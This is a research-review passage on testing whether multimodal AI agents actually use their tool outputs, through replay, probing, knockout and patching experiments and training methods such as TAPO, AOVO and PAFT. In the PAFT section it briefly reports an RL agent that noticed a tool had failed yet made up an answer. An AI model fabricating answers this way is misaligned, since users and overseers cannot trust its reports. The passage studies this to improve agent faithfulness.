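The earlier finding that 43 of 309 right answers (13.9%) became wrong after a false tool result also comes from these before-and-after answers. To find the 309 cases, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 calls and had a vision-language model compare each output with the picture. The model classed 802 of the outputs as checkable. The researchers suggest that the agent sometimes relies on a tool's output more than on the picture itself. If so, the agent reads the output but gives it too much weight.

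Whether 13.9% is high depends on how often right answers become wrong after any call. The study doesn't report this rate, but we can estimate it from the other figures. Since 11.8% of calls corrected a wrong answer, the agent was right before at most 88.2% of calls. And since 9.9% of all calls made a right answer wrong, at least 11.2% of right answers became wrong. If the agent was right before about 70% of calls, which is close to its final accuracy, the rate was about 14%.

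So right answers seem to go wrong about as often after tool calls in general as after calls that return something false. This comparison is rough, because the checkable calls may differ from the rest, but it makes the 43 cases weak evidence of excessive trust. The simulated detector message that made the model doubt a plainly visible object is much better evidence. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted the picture raised the probability it gave to the object being there only from 0.142 to 0.461.

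The count of 309 is also uncertain. It depends on labels that differed between two labelling runs for 35% of the calls, so some outputs labelled "wrong" may have been correct.

### Replaying the evidence to another model

Another way to score a run is to test whether its observations would help another model. *OpenVisTool* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2026) took runs from two fine-tuned agents, removed the reasoning and final answers, and gave the remaining tool calls and observations to the original Qwen3.5-9B, together with the question and image. If the second model does better with this material than without it, the material must contain something useful.

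Both agents were fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B. One was trained on recorded runs with correct answers, and the other only on runs that were both correct and useful to a second model. The table gives the original model's average scores on three benchmarks.

| What the original model received | OpenVisTool-Bench | Agentic-MME | VTC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and image only | 33.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 |
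| Also calls and observations from the agent trained on correct runs | 42.1 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Also calls and observations from the agent trained on correct and useful runs | 44.5 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

The replayed material helped on every benchmark. When the original model called the tools itself, it scored only 32.1 on OpenVisTool-Bench. It was evidently much better at using good evidence than at gathering it. An agent's low score with a tool may mean that it aims the tool badly, even if it can read the results.

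But the replay doesn't show whether the first agent used the tool's output. Suppose the invoice agent calls its text reader, ignores the result and takes the total from the photograph. A second model will still benefit from receiving {"total": 418.20}, so the run will score well.

Some of the benefit may also come from the calls, since a crop's coordinates show the second model where to look. Replaying the calls without the observations would measure this, but Xiang and colleagues don't report such a test.

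They also used the replay to judge individual runs when selecting training data. The second model answered each question four times with the calls and observations and four times without. A run passed if its final answer was correct and the second model's success rate was at least 0.25 higher with the calls and observations, or one more correct answer out of four. A difference that small often arises by chance. If the second model had a one-in-four chance of answering correctly in either condition, a run with a correct final answer but useless observations would still pass about a third of the time. A training set can tolerate some such mistakes, but four attempts per condition are too few to show whether a particular run contained useful evidence.

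## Measuring the use of tool output inside the model

A recorded run contains only what the agent wrote and received. If a model's weights are public, a tester can also examine the calculations that lead from an observation to the answer. A probe checks whether the observation's content is present at some point in the network. Attention knockout stops later parts of the context from attending to the observation, and activation patching copies activations from one run into another.

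No published study appears to apply any of these methods to tool results in a trained multimodal agent. The nearest evidence comes from studies of vision-language models answering questions about ordinary images, and from studies of whether language models rely on memory or on text in their context.

### Hidden states and attention

A vision-language model turns both text and images into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers (Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28). At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the layer updates. Attention lets a token draw information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, in proportions called attention weights. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state, so a tool output can affect the prediction only if its information reaches that position.

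When the invoice agent's text reader returns {"total": 418.20}, the number can reach the last token directly or through tokens in between, such as the agent's reasoning.

### Decoding the observation with a probe

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that learns to predict some property from a model's hidden states. For the invoice agent, a tester could have the tool return many different totals, record the hidden state just before each answer, and train a probe to predict a digit of the returned total. The returned totals would have to differ from the printed ones, or the probe might detect the number in the photograph instead.

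A successful probe shows that the observation's content reached that position, but the model may not use it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a linear probe could predict from agents' hidden states whether they needed a tool, even when the agents failed to act on this information. The invoice agent could likewise carry the tool's total in its hidden states while taking its answer from the photograph.

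A tester has to change a hidden state to show that it affects behaviour. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* did this for the choice of tool. Adding the average difference between the hidden states for two tools made models switch from one to the other in 77% to 100% of simple prompts.

### Blocking attention to the observation

Attention starts with a score for each earlier token, and the model converts these scores into weights:

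weight of token j = exp(score of j) / Σ exp(score of k), summed over all the tokens k it can attend to

Attention knockout sets chosen attention scores to −∞. Since exp(−∞) = 0, the corresponding tokens get no weight, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. The tester can then check whether the answer changes. The text stays the same, so there is no empty placeholder that could affect the answer.

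But information can bypass the block. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) stopped the answer position from attending to the question and found that the question's content still reached it through the punctuation and instructions between them. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) notes that text processed before the block keeps any image information it has already absorbed.

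The agent's own reasoning creates the same problem as when a tester swaps the crops in a finished run, because the agent can copy the number from its notes. To prevent this, the tester would need to block every later token's access to the observation from the moment it arrives and let the agent write the rest of the run again.

*When Not to Imitate* (2026) applied knockout to text-only agents that retrieve skill descriptions with notes on when each skill doesn't apply. Blocking attention to these notes raised Qwen3-8B's preference for a wrong tool by 3.45 logits (the raw scores a model converts into probabilities), but Qwen3-14B's by only 0.27. The notes therefore influenced which tool the agents chose, though the notes are instructions, not tool results.

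### Copying activity between runs

*PatchLens* (2026) explains activation patching with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The tester reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces one hidden state with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that hidden state carried information about the location.

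Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure how far the answer moves with a normalised score:

R = (P_patched − P_original) / (P_other − P_original)

Each P is the probability of the other run's answer. Suppose the invoice agent's tool returns 418.20 in the original run and 481.20 in the other. The agent gives 481.20 a probability of 0.02 in the original run and 0.82 in the other. The tester then repeats the original run, but at layer 10 copies in the observation's hidden states from the other run, and the probability rises to 0.62. The score is

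R = (0.62 − 0.02) / (0.82 − 0.02) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

so the copied states moved the answer three quarters of the way to 481.20. If the same patch at layer 20 scored only 0.05, the number would already have passed to other tokens by then. Patching the reasoning or the last token could show where it went.

The score's denominator is the effect of an ordinary counterfactual replacement. If the agent takes its answer from the photograph, replacing the observation might raise the probability of 481.20 only from 0.02 to 0.03. Dividing by 0.01 would then make tiny fluctuations look like large effects. Salazar and colleagues avoid most such cases by using only pairs of images for which the model answers both questions correctly. Patching can therefore trace how an observation reaches the answer, but a tester first needs evidence that the observation affects the answer at all. Visual Evidence Gain,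 which replaces a crop without altering hidden states, could provide that evidence.

The two observations must also have the same number of tokens, so that each hidden state has a counterpart. Two crops, for example, would need to be the same size. Both totals start with 4, so if the model writes numbers one digit at a time, the tester would supply the 4 and compare the probabilities of 1 and 8 as the next digit.

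### How image information reaches an answer

Salazar and colleagues used patching to test whether the last token reads an image directly or gets the information from the question's tokens, which come after the image and can absorb its content. Their models had to recognise an object, say where one object was relative to another, or locate an object in the picture. The researchers ran pairs of images with the same question but different answers, then copied the question tokens' hidden states from one run into the other at every layer, so that the question tokens and the image supported different answers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Qwen3-VL-4B gave the answer supported by the question tokens.

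| Task | Simple shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Relating two objects | 98.0 | 91.4 |
| Locating an object | 0.0 | 89.9 |

The route depends on the task and sometimes on the kind of picture. Adding a list of possible answers to the prompt also moved object recognition towards the route through the text, so a tester who adds answer options to make scoring easier may change the process under study.

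Knockout, which stopped the last token from attending to the image, did not lower accuracy on object recognition, even though patching had shown that the model normally used this route. Salazar and colleagues attribute this to a fallback route through the question tokens. To check that this fallback route could work, they replaced the image with noise and copied in the text tokens' hidden states from a run with the real image. The model still chose the correct answer at least 82% of the time in every task.

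Knockout therefore shows whether a model can do the task without a route, while patching shows whether the model normally uses it. The same distinction applies to tool-free runs, which can succeed even when the agent normally reads its tool's output.

Earlier knockout studies disagreed about the route image information takes through the model. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) found that the question's tokens store information about the whole image. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that image information always passes through the question, while another study supported a direct route. The fallback route may explain some of this disagreement.

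*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) patched nine models using pairs of pictures, such as a blue banana and a yellow one. Copying only the text tokens' hidden states changed at most 2% of answers, which fits the direct route for recognition. Text-only research commonly copies just the last token's state, but this did not work here because visual information was spread over many image tokens. A tester who patched only the last token could wrongly conclude that an agent had ignored its crop.

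Fixed markers in the prompt can also carry information. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that image information went directly only to the last token and the markers that show whose turn it is. Salazar and colleagues did not block such markers and suggest this may be why blocking the last token's access to the question had little effect. An agent's context usually has markers around each tool result, so a knockout test has to cover these too.

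Crops add another bypass, because an agent that loses access to its crop can still fall back on the original photograph.

### Memory against context

When a tool's output contradicts the supplier prices an invoice agent has memorised, the agent has to choose between them. Varlamov and colleagues measured such choices from answers alone, but other researchers have looked for the mechanism inside the model. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) studied vision-language models given images that contradicted their stored knowledge. A small set of attention heads (units that each calculate their own attention weights) in the upper layers determined which source the model followed. Attention pushed the output towards the image, while the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, pushed it towards memory.

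*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes two related faults in text-only models. Attention heads can lose information they took from the context, or feed-forward blocks can overwrite it with memorised facts. Either fault could make an agent ignore an observation it had initially taken in.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that "memory heads" and "context heads" can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. A tester therefore may not be able to identify these heads once and then monitor them, because a set identified with questions about capital cities might behave differently with invoices.

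### Detecting memory when both sources agree

If the tool returns the same price the agent has memorised, there is no conflict to study. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) looked for internal signs of memory in a similar situation, where a language model receives a passage it may have seen in training.

They used 250 passages of 128 tokens from WikiMIA, a dataset for detecting training data. Half came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and had probably been in the models' training data. The rest came from after February 2018, and the researchers treated them as unseen. Each model generated text with and without the passage in its context. At selected layers, the researchers calculated

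s = (h_with − h_without) · v

where h is the last token's hidden state in each condition and v is the direction along which these differences vary most. This gave 10 to 23 numbers per passage, depending on the model, and a simple classifier used them to predict whether the passage was old or new.

Yu and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen old passage a higher score than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. The best methods based on the probability the model assigned to the passage reached only 0.55 to 0.60.

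The researchers ran several controls:

- Using new passages on topics similar to the old ones changed the AUC by no more than 0.06 in the three models tested.
- Shuffling the old and new labels reduced it to about 0.5.
- Four different prompt templates gave similar results, with a standard deviation below 0.02.

On a second dataset, based on books, the AUC was 0.84 to 0.97. On a third, MIMIR, it fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference in origin between MIMIR's seen and unseen passages, but such a difference would normally make the two groups easier to tell apart. The WikiMIA classifier may instead partly detect how old a passage is. The same-topic control doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't match the passages by date.

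The study's interventions are inconclusive. Patching the last token's hidden state changed the AUC by less than 0.01, perhaps because later layers recovered the information from other positions. Adding noise to every token across a block of layers lowered the AUC by 0.02 for a Llama model, 0.05 for a Mistral model and 0.41 for a Qwen model, but the Qwen block largely overlapped with early layers where noise was destructive in all three models. The AUC measures how well the classifier worked, so none of these results show whether the models' text came from memory.

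Even a perfect classifier would show only that a model had probably seen a passage before. The model could still have read the copy in its context, and Yu and colleagues say their method cannot identify the source of any individual answer. For the invoice agent, the method might help distinguish invoices in the training set from new ones, but it would not show whether the agent took a particular total from its tool.

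### What researchers have measured in agents

The closest internal measurement in a trained multimodal agent uses attention weights, without knockout or patching. For *FaithEyes*, Wang and colleagues replayed correct runs of the agent that judges its own crops, with and without the verdicts in its context. They combined attention over the last four layers, which captures some indirect routes, and counted only the most attended tokens in each part of the context. For the V* benchmark, the table gives the attention from the answer, multiplied by 10,000.

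| Part of the context | Without verdicts | With verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 138.4 | 132.3 |
| Helpful returned images | 54.1 | 58.4 |
| Unhelpful returned images | 10.1 | 7.5 |
| Verdicts | 0.0 | 133.7 |
| Question | 841.4 | 781.8 |
| Agent's reasoning | 864.1 | 911.4 |

Helpful images received about five times as much attention as unhelpful ones even without the verdicts, so the model seems to distinguish between them. But Wang and colleagues warn that attention only correlates with reliance. A token can attend strongly to an image without this affecting the answer, because later layers may discard the information.

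Low attention to the crop is just as ambiguous. The agent may have read the crop while writing its reasoning and taken the answer from that reasoning. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in text-only search agents, which gave most of their attention to their own reasoning although the observations were far longer. Removing old observations often left accuracy unchanged, perhaps because the reasoning already contained the relevant information.

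Researchers have used patching to study how language models decide to call tools. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) paired requests whose verb asked for analysis with requests whose verb asked for action. Copying the last token's hidden state at layer 24 from the action prompt made the model call a tool on every held-out analysis prompt. The model makes this decision before the tool returns any output, so the experiment can't show whether the model would read that output.

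### The missing experiment

The results of a patching study of tool outputs would depend heavily on which substitute observation it used. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that patching results vary with the pair of inputs, the number of hidden states copied at once and the measure of success. If the invoice agent's crop of the total is paired with a crop of the supplier's address, patching may transfer signs of a bad crop as well as the absence of the total.

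A better pair would differ only in the printed digits. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) made similar pairs by using an image generator to remove one object from a picture and fill in the background. For the invoice, the tester could change 418.20 to 481.20 in the crop and leave the photograph too blurred to read. Patching activations at the crop, the reasoning and the last token in each layer, before and after fine-tuning, would then show whether training changed how information from the crop reaches the answer.

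The score is unreliable for runs in which swapping the crops doesn't change the answer, so the tester would have to leave them out. But the agent may be ignoring the tool's output in those runs, so the study would need to report how many there were.

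## Training experiments that change whether agents read

Tests on a finished agent can show that it ignores its crops but not why, which training experiments can help explain. If researchers change one part of the training and the agent starts to depend on its observations, that part probably contributed to the problem. Researchers have changed the reward, the choice of questions and the demonstrations. Few then replaced the observations to see whether the agent's behaviour changed, so much of the evidence is about how well agents aim their tools and how much the tools help.

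### The outcome-only hypothesis

A common explanation for why agents ignore tool outputs is that outcome-only RL rewards useful and useless tool calls alike. Hou and colleagues blame rewards that depend mainly on the final answer, or on whether the agent called a tool at all. They also point out that on hard questions, where most early attempts fail, an attempt that uses the tool well but reaches the wrong answer gets no reward.

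A reward for correct answers can still train an agent to read tool outputs on questions where reading makes a correct answer more likely. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a question about an invoice total and reads the crop in eight of them. If the total is clear in the photograph, six attempts in each group might succeed, and training then favours neither group. If the total is blurred in the photograph, perhaps six of the attempts that read the crop succeed and only two of the others. The average reward is then 0.5. The attempts that read the crop score 0.25 above it on average and the others 0.25 below, so training favours reading.

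The evidence of ignored crops is strongest for DeepEyes, but its training reward included a bonus for zooming. That bonus gave it an incentive to keep making calls it didn't need, so DeepEyes isn't a pure example of outcome-only RL.

A matched experiment would start several RL runs from one SFT checkpoint, with the same questions, tools and number of steps. One run would reward only the answer, another would add a bonus for calling the tool, and a third would add a reward for useful observations. The tester would then replace the crops given to each trained agent and to the starting checkpoint, since an agent may already ignore its crops after SFT. If the hypothesis is right, the agent rewarded for useful observations should depend on its crops more than the others do. Each reward would need several training runs, because runs with the same reward can also differ.

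### Rewarding crops that show the object

The nearest thing to this experiment is the training of CodeV, the agent that crops images by writing Python. Hou and colleagues call their method Tool-Aware Policy Optimization (TAPO). It is a form of GRPO with the reward

R = λ_acc × r_acc + λ_tool × r_tool

where r_acc scores the final answer, r_tool scores the use of tools, and the λs are weights. The weight on tools is the smaller of the two, so that correct answers matter most. The tool score is an average over the n blocks of code in a run:

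r_tool = (1/n) × Σ rₜ, summed over the n blocks

Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scores each block. It receives the question, the tool's output and details such as coordinates, but not the agent's code or reasoning. Under its prompt, an image scores 1 if it clearly contains at least one object from the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. If the invoice agent first crops the supplier's address and then the total, its tool score is (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625. Obvious misuse, such as code that only reads and saves the image, gets a negative score. On questions that don't require a visual search, the tool score stays near zero except for penalties, so that the agent doesn't learn to make unnecessary calls.

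Hou and colleagues compared several rewards, starting from the same SFT model. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is the average of these three benchmarks and a test of basic visual perception.

| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 76.4 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 61.7 |
| RL, answer reward only | 82.7 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 67.5 |
| RL, tool reward judged by GPT-5-nano | 84.3 | 74.8 | 71.1 | 68.7 |
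| RL, tool reward judged by Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.8 | 76.1 | 71.2 | 69.7 |

Most of the improvement came from RL with the answer reward alone. The tool reward added about two points to the average and four correct answers on V*.

It had a clearer effect on the agent's calls. With only the answer reward, the agent drifted towards reasoning in text without tools. This supports the idea that the reward shapes tool use, but the agent stopped calling tools rather than continuing to call them and ignoring the results. Useless calls may persist mainly when something else encourages them, such as DeepEyes's bonus or a prompt that asks for tool use.

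The finished CodeV also aimed its crops better than other agents. On V*, it matched DeepEyes's accuracy of 84.8%, but about 80% of its correct answers came with a crop that showed a relevant object, compared with 57% for DeepEyes. The two agents also differ in their tools, demonstrations and training questions, so the tool reward may not explain the whole gap. The proper control would have been the agent trained with only the answer reward, but Hou and colleagues don't report this figure for it.

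### Training on the test's own score

The crop check is a weaker test for CodeV than for the other agents, because CodeV's training rewarded almost exactly what the check measures. The reward and test prompts both ask whether the image clearly shows an object mentioned in the question. Hou and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge for the test, which guards against an agent that has learned to exploit one judge's mistakes. Using a different judge doesn't help if both judges accept crops that show only one of the objects in the question.

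TAPO also rewards a good crop even if the agent then ignores it, so a high score on the crop check shows only that CodeV learned to crop the right region.

The replacement test is better evidence of reading, because CodeV never trained on replaced images. In it, CodeV changed its later calls far more often than DeepEyes or Pixel Reasoner. Hou and colleagues credit this to TAPO. But the SFT demonstrations had already taught the agent to refine its crops over multiple rounds, so it may have learned to retry bad crops before RL began. Running the same test on the SFT checkpoint and on the agent trained with only the answer reward would show how much TAPO contributed.

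CodeV still makes some poor crops. In a run that Hou and colleagues present as unfaithful, the agent was asked where a person stood relative to a recycling bin. Its first crop missed the bin, so it requested a second, which covered 73% of the original picture. It then wrote that this image confirmed its answer.

### Choosing questions where observations matter

If an answer reward teaches agents to read tool outputs only on questions where those outputs help, researchers could change the questions without changing the reward. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called AOVO. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has a text reader, a chart reader and an object detector that returns crops.

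To sort the questions, they stop the agent partway through a run and let it finish several times from the same point, four times without a tool result and four times with a result from each tool. They compare the success rates:

Δ = success rate with the result − success rate without it

A question is "repairable" if some tool gives a Δ of at least 0.5, or two more correct answers out of four. It is "harmful" if no tool meets that standard and the tool the agent would have chosen gives a Δ of −0.5 or less. Of the rest, the agent nearly always answers "saturated" questions correctly and "hard" ones incorrectly, with or without a tool result. The remaining questions are "reasoning-dominated": the agent's success varies, mostly for reasons unrelated to the tool. When the researchers compared two sets of attempts without any tool result, 2.3% of cases counted as repairable or harmful by chance,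 compared with 53% with real results.

RL may reinforce useless tool calls on reasoning-dominated questions. If an attempt succeeds through good reasoning but also includes a useless call, the reward strengthens both. Cui and colleagues therefore made only 10% of their RL questions reasoning-dominated. Another 50% were repairable, 25% harmful and 15% hard, and they excluded saturated questions. Every 100 steps, they remeasured the effect of tool results and adjusted the mixture. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

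They then varied the starting mixture. The table shows how often the trained agent called a tool, the net effect of having tools on its score on OCRBench (a test of reading text in images), and its average accuracy on six perception benchmarks.

| Starting mixture for RL | Runs with a call (%) | Net effect of tools (points) | Perception accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.2 | +4.4 | 82.6 |
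| No repairable questions | 1.2 | Too few calls to measure | 76.6 |
| Four times the weight on repairable | 98.1 | −4.3 | 81.2 |
| No harmful questions | 83.4 | −3.5 | 80.2 |
| Four times the weight on harmful | 6.9 | Too few calls to measure | 77.3 |
| Four times the weight on reasoning-dominated | 72.8 | −3.1 | 78.9 |

These results are strong evidence that the choice of questions affects tool use, because the reward was the same in every row. They also show again that accuracy is a poor measure of whether tools help. Putting more weight on repairable questions lowered perception accuracy by only 1.4 points, but on OCRBench the tools went from helping the agent to hurting it. An agent trained mostly on questions where tools help learns to call them all the time, so it also needs examples where a call does harm.

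With the standard mixture, tool calls on OCRBench corrected more answers and made fewer correct answers wrong as training went on. When Ma and colleagues trained crop-and-zoom agents with an answer reward, they found mainly the reduction in harm. The outcome-only hypothesis is incomplete, because an answer reward can teach useful tool calls if the training questions are suitable. On MathVision, where the difficulty is mostly in the reasoning, the net effect of tools stayed near zero.

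The comparison with ordinary GRPO is harder to interpret. Ordinary GRPO had a perception accuracy of 78.8% and a net effect of +0.6 points on OCRBench, compared with 80.6% and +3.3 points for a version of AOVO that kept the starting mixture throughout. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to their choice of questions, but they also say the ordinary run was trained on the same data. The comparison between the fixed and adjusted mixtures is safer. Adjusting the mixture raised accuracy by 2.0 points and the net effect by 1.1 points.

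None of these measurements replaces a tool's result with a wrong one. Both Δ and the net effect of having tools combine the effect of making a call with the effect of what the tool returns. Some repairable questions might be ones where a second look at any image would have helped. Repeating the sorting procedure with results from the wrong part of the picture would identify these cases.

### Filtering demonstrations by usefulness

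The same idea can apply to SFT. If the stronger model that writes the demonstrations could have answered without its tools, the fine-tuned model may learn only that tool calls accompany correct answers. Xiang and colleagues tried to remove such demonstrations in *OpenVisTool*.

The researchers first kept only questions that Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly in at most two of four attempts without tools. A stronger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, then answered these questions with tools. The researchers kept only the correct runs whose tool calls and observations helped Qwen3.5-9B in the replay test. This left about 42,000 runs on charts, tables, screenshots, visual search and web pages.

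SFT on the filtered runs raised Qwen3.5-9B's score with tools from 32.1% to 45.8% on the researchers' own benchmark. To find out what the filters contributed, Xiang and colleagues trained the same model on other sets of demonstrations with the same training budget:

- Runs that only had to be correct produced a model that scored 1.7 points lower.
- Runs that only had to be useful, including some with wrong answers, produced a model that scored 3.4 points lower.
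- Demonstrations that solved the same questions without tools gave the worst result of all.

The usefulness filter therefore helped, but seems to account for only a small part of the improvement. The earlier screening had already removed many questions that didn't need a tool, and the filter lets some useless runs through by chance. The 1.7-point difference, measured on one model, could also be partly chance.

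The usefulness filter, like Cui and colleagues' choice of questions, should encourage reading because the observations in these runs probably help to predict the answer. But Xiang and colleagues tested the result only through accuracy and replay, which can't show whether the agents use their observations. Replacing the observations given to models trained with and without the filter would directly test whether it taught them to read.

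### Adding failures to the demonstrations

Ordinary demonstrations also lack failures, which may be why the SFT agent in the scrambled database ignored instructions to use another tool. Lv and colleagues tested this explanation with Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT), which replaces 30% of the clean demonstrations with altered ones. It makes three kinds of change:

- **Altered feedback.** The tool returns an unexpected message, such as a notice that a value is out of date, and the demonstration shows how to recover. If a normal run contains call a and observation o, the altered run contains a, the unexpected message, a corrected call a′ and then o.
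- **Fatal errors.** A tool that the task requires fails and has no substitute, and the demonstration ends with a refusal to answer.
- **Renamed tools.** Another model rewrites the tools' names and descriptions but keeps their meaning.

The agents took four difficult tests. In the forbidden-tool test, a tool keeps its familiar name but its description rules out its old use. In the redirection test, a message sends the agent to another tool. In the reversed-order test, the agent must use two tools in the opposite order from training, because the second tool needs the first one's output. The fatal-error test measures how often the agent correctly refuses to answer. The table gives results after 800 training steps. The first three columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline with unaltered tasks.

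| Training | Forbidden tool | Redirection | Reversed order | Correct refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| Full PAFT | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |
| Altered feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Renamed tools only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |

Adding failures to the same kind of training nearly removed the problem, which is good evidence that clean demonstrations caused much of it. Each change mainly repaired the matching fault. Adding altered feedback fixed redirection but not refusal, and adding fatal errors fixed little besides refusal. Renaming tools helped most with the forbidden tool and the reversed order, both of which require the agent to read the tools' descriptions.

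The accuracy figures probably mix general skill with resistance to the alterations. After only 200 steps, PAFT models scored 23 to 29 points above the baseline on altered tasks. The alterations can't have made the tasks that much easier, so the baseline was probably the ordinary SFT model's score, which was still low at that stage. The mixing matters less at 800 steps, when ordinary SFT had nearly reached its best score on unaltered tasks.

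### Reading or a wider set of templates

PAFT may have taught the agent to read its observations, or only to recognise a few more kinds of message. Lv and colleagues say they generated the alterations without knowing the variations in the test. But their examples of altered feedback include redirection to another tool, and their fatal errors closely match the refusal test. The agent could have learned one response to messages that mention another tool and another to messages that report a fatal error.

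The weak transfer between components fits this explanation. An agent trained only on altered feedback refused just 1.7% of impossible tasks, even though it had learned to respond to unexpected messages. However, an agent can read an error message and still not refuse. The RL agent in the same study often recognised that a tool had failed but made up an answer, because its training had never rewarded a refusal. An agent trained on altered feedback might likewise detect a fatal error but not have learned that it can stop.

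Full PAFT requires some attention to content. The agent has to switch tools after one kind of message and refuse after another, and it did both well. If the names of the substitute tools vary, it also has to take the right name from the message. This is more than the agent learned from ordinary SFT, but a template with a slot for the tool's name could produce the same behaviour. A stricter test would use a kind of failure absent from training, such as a genuine result for the wrong place or a list with half its entries missing.

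In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou and colleagues tested a model on a kind of failure absent from its training data. They trained Qwen2.5-3B using the code and settings of an existing RL method for text-only tool use, but on altered data. The 16 kinds of alteration affected the user's request and the list of tools, never the tools' results. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy on unaltered tasks was about the same (64.3% against 63.8%), and the drop caused by a failed first call was about 27% smaller.

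So training on one part of the agent's input can improve its response to changes in another. But Zhou and colleagues think the model became more persistent at retrying, which raises its score on their test whether or not it reads the error. The improvement may therefore come from a useful retrying habit rather than from reading.

### One caption or many

Varying the wording of tool results in training could also prevent a model from tying its behaviour to one format, as varied prompts did for the Sokoban players. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *In-Context VLA* with a model that controls a robot arm. Software tools locate the gripper and the objects in the camera image and estimate their depth. A program turns these measurements into a short caption saying, for example, that the mug is to the right of the gripper and farther away. The model receives the caption with the image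 and the instruction, and chooses the robot's movements.

The researchers trained one version of the model on captions with a single fixed wording and the other on many wordings of the same facts, which varied in vocabulary, level of detail and point of view. They tested both in simulation with the original instructions and with paraphrases that included new names for the objects.

| Captions in training | Success with original instructions (%) | Success with paraphrased instructions (%) |
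|---|---|---|
| One template | 95.8 | 77.2 |
| Varied wording | 97.4 | 94.6 |

On the original instructions, the two versions differed by less than two points, so an ordinary benchmark would hardly distinguish them. When the instructions were paraphrased, the single-template version dropped 18.6 points and the other only 2.8. But the captions stayed the same, so this experiment doesn't test whether the model understands tool results in a new format. It suggests that varied tool text can make a model more flexible about language in general.

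The study also tested the captions more directly. Success fell from 97.4% to 84.3% when the model's own guesses replaced the tools' measurements, so accurate captions clearly helped. Success was also only 89.7% when the model was trained to predict the caption's words as well as the movements, which supports the usual practice of leaving observations out of the loss, at least for this robot.

To test whether the model reads the captions, the researchers could reword them for both versions and then change the facts in them. If the model relies on a caption that puts the mug on the wrong side of the gripper, the arm should move the wrong way, unless the model can detect the mistake from the camera image.
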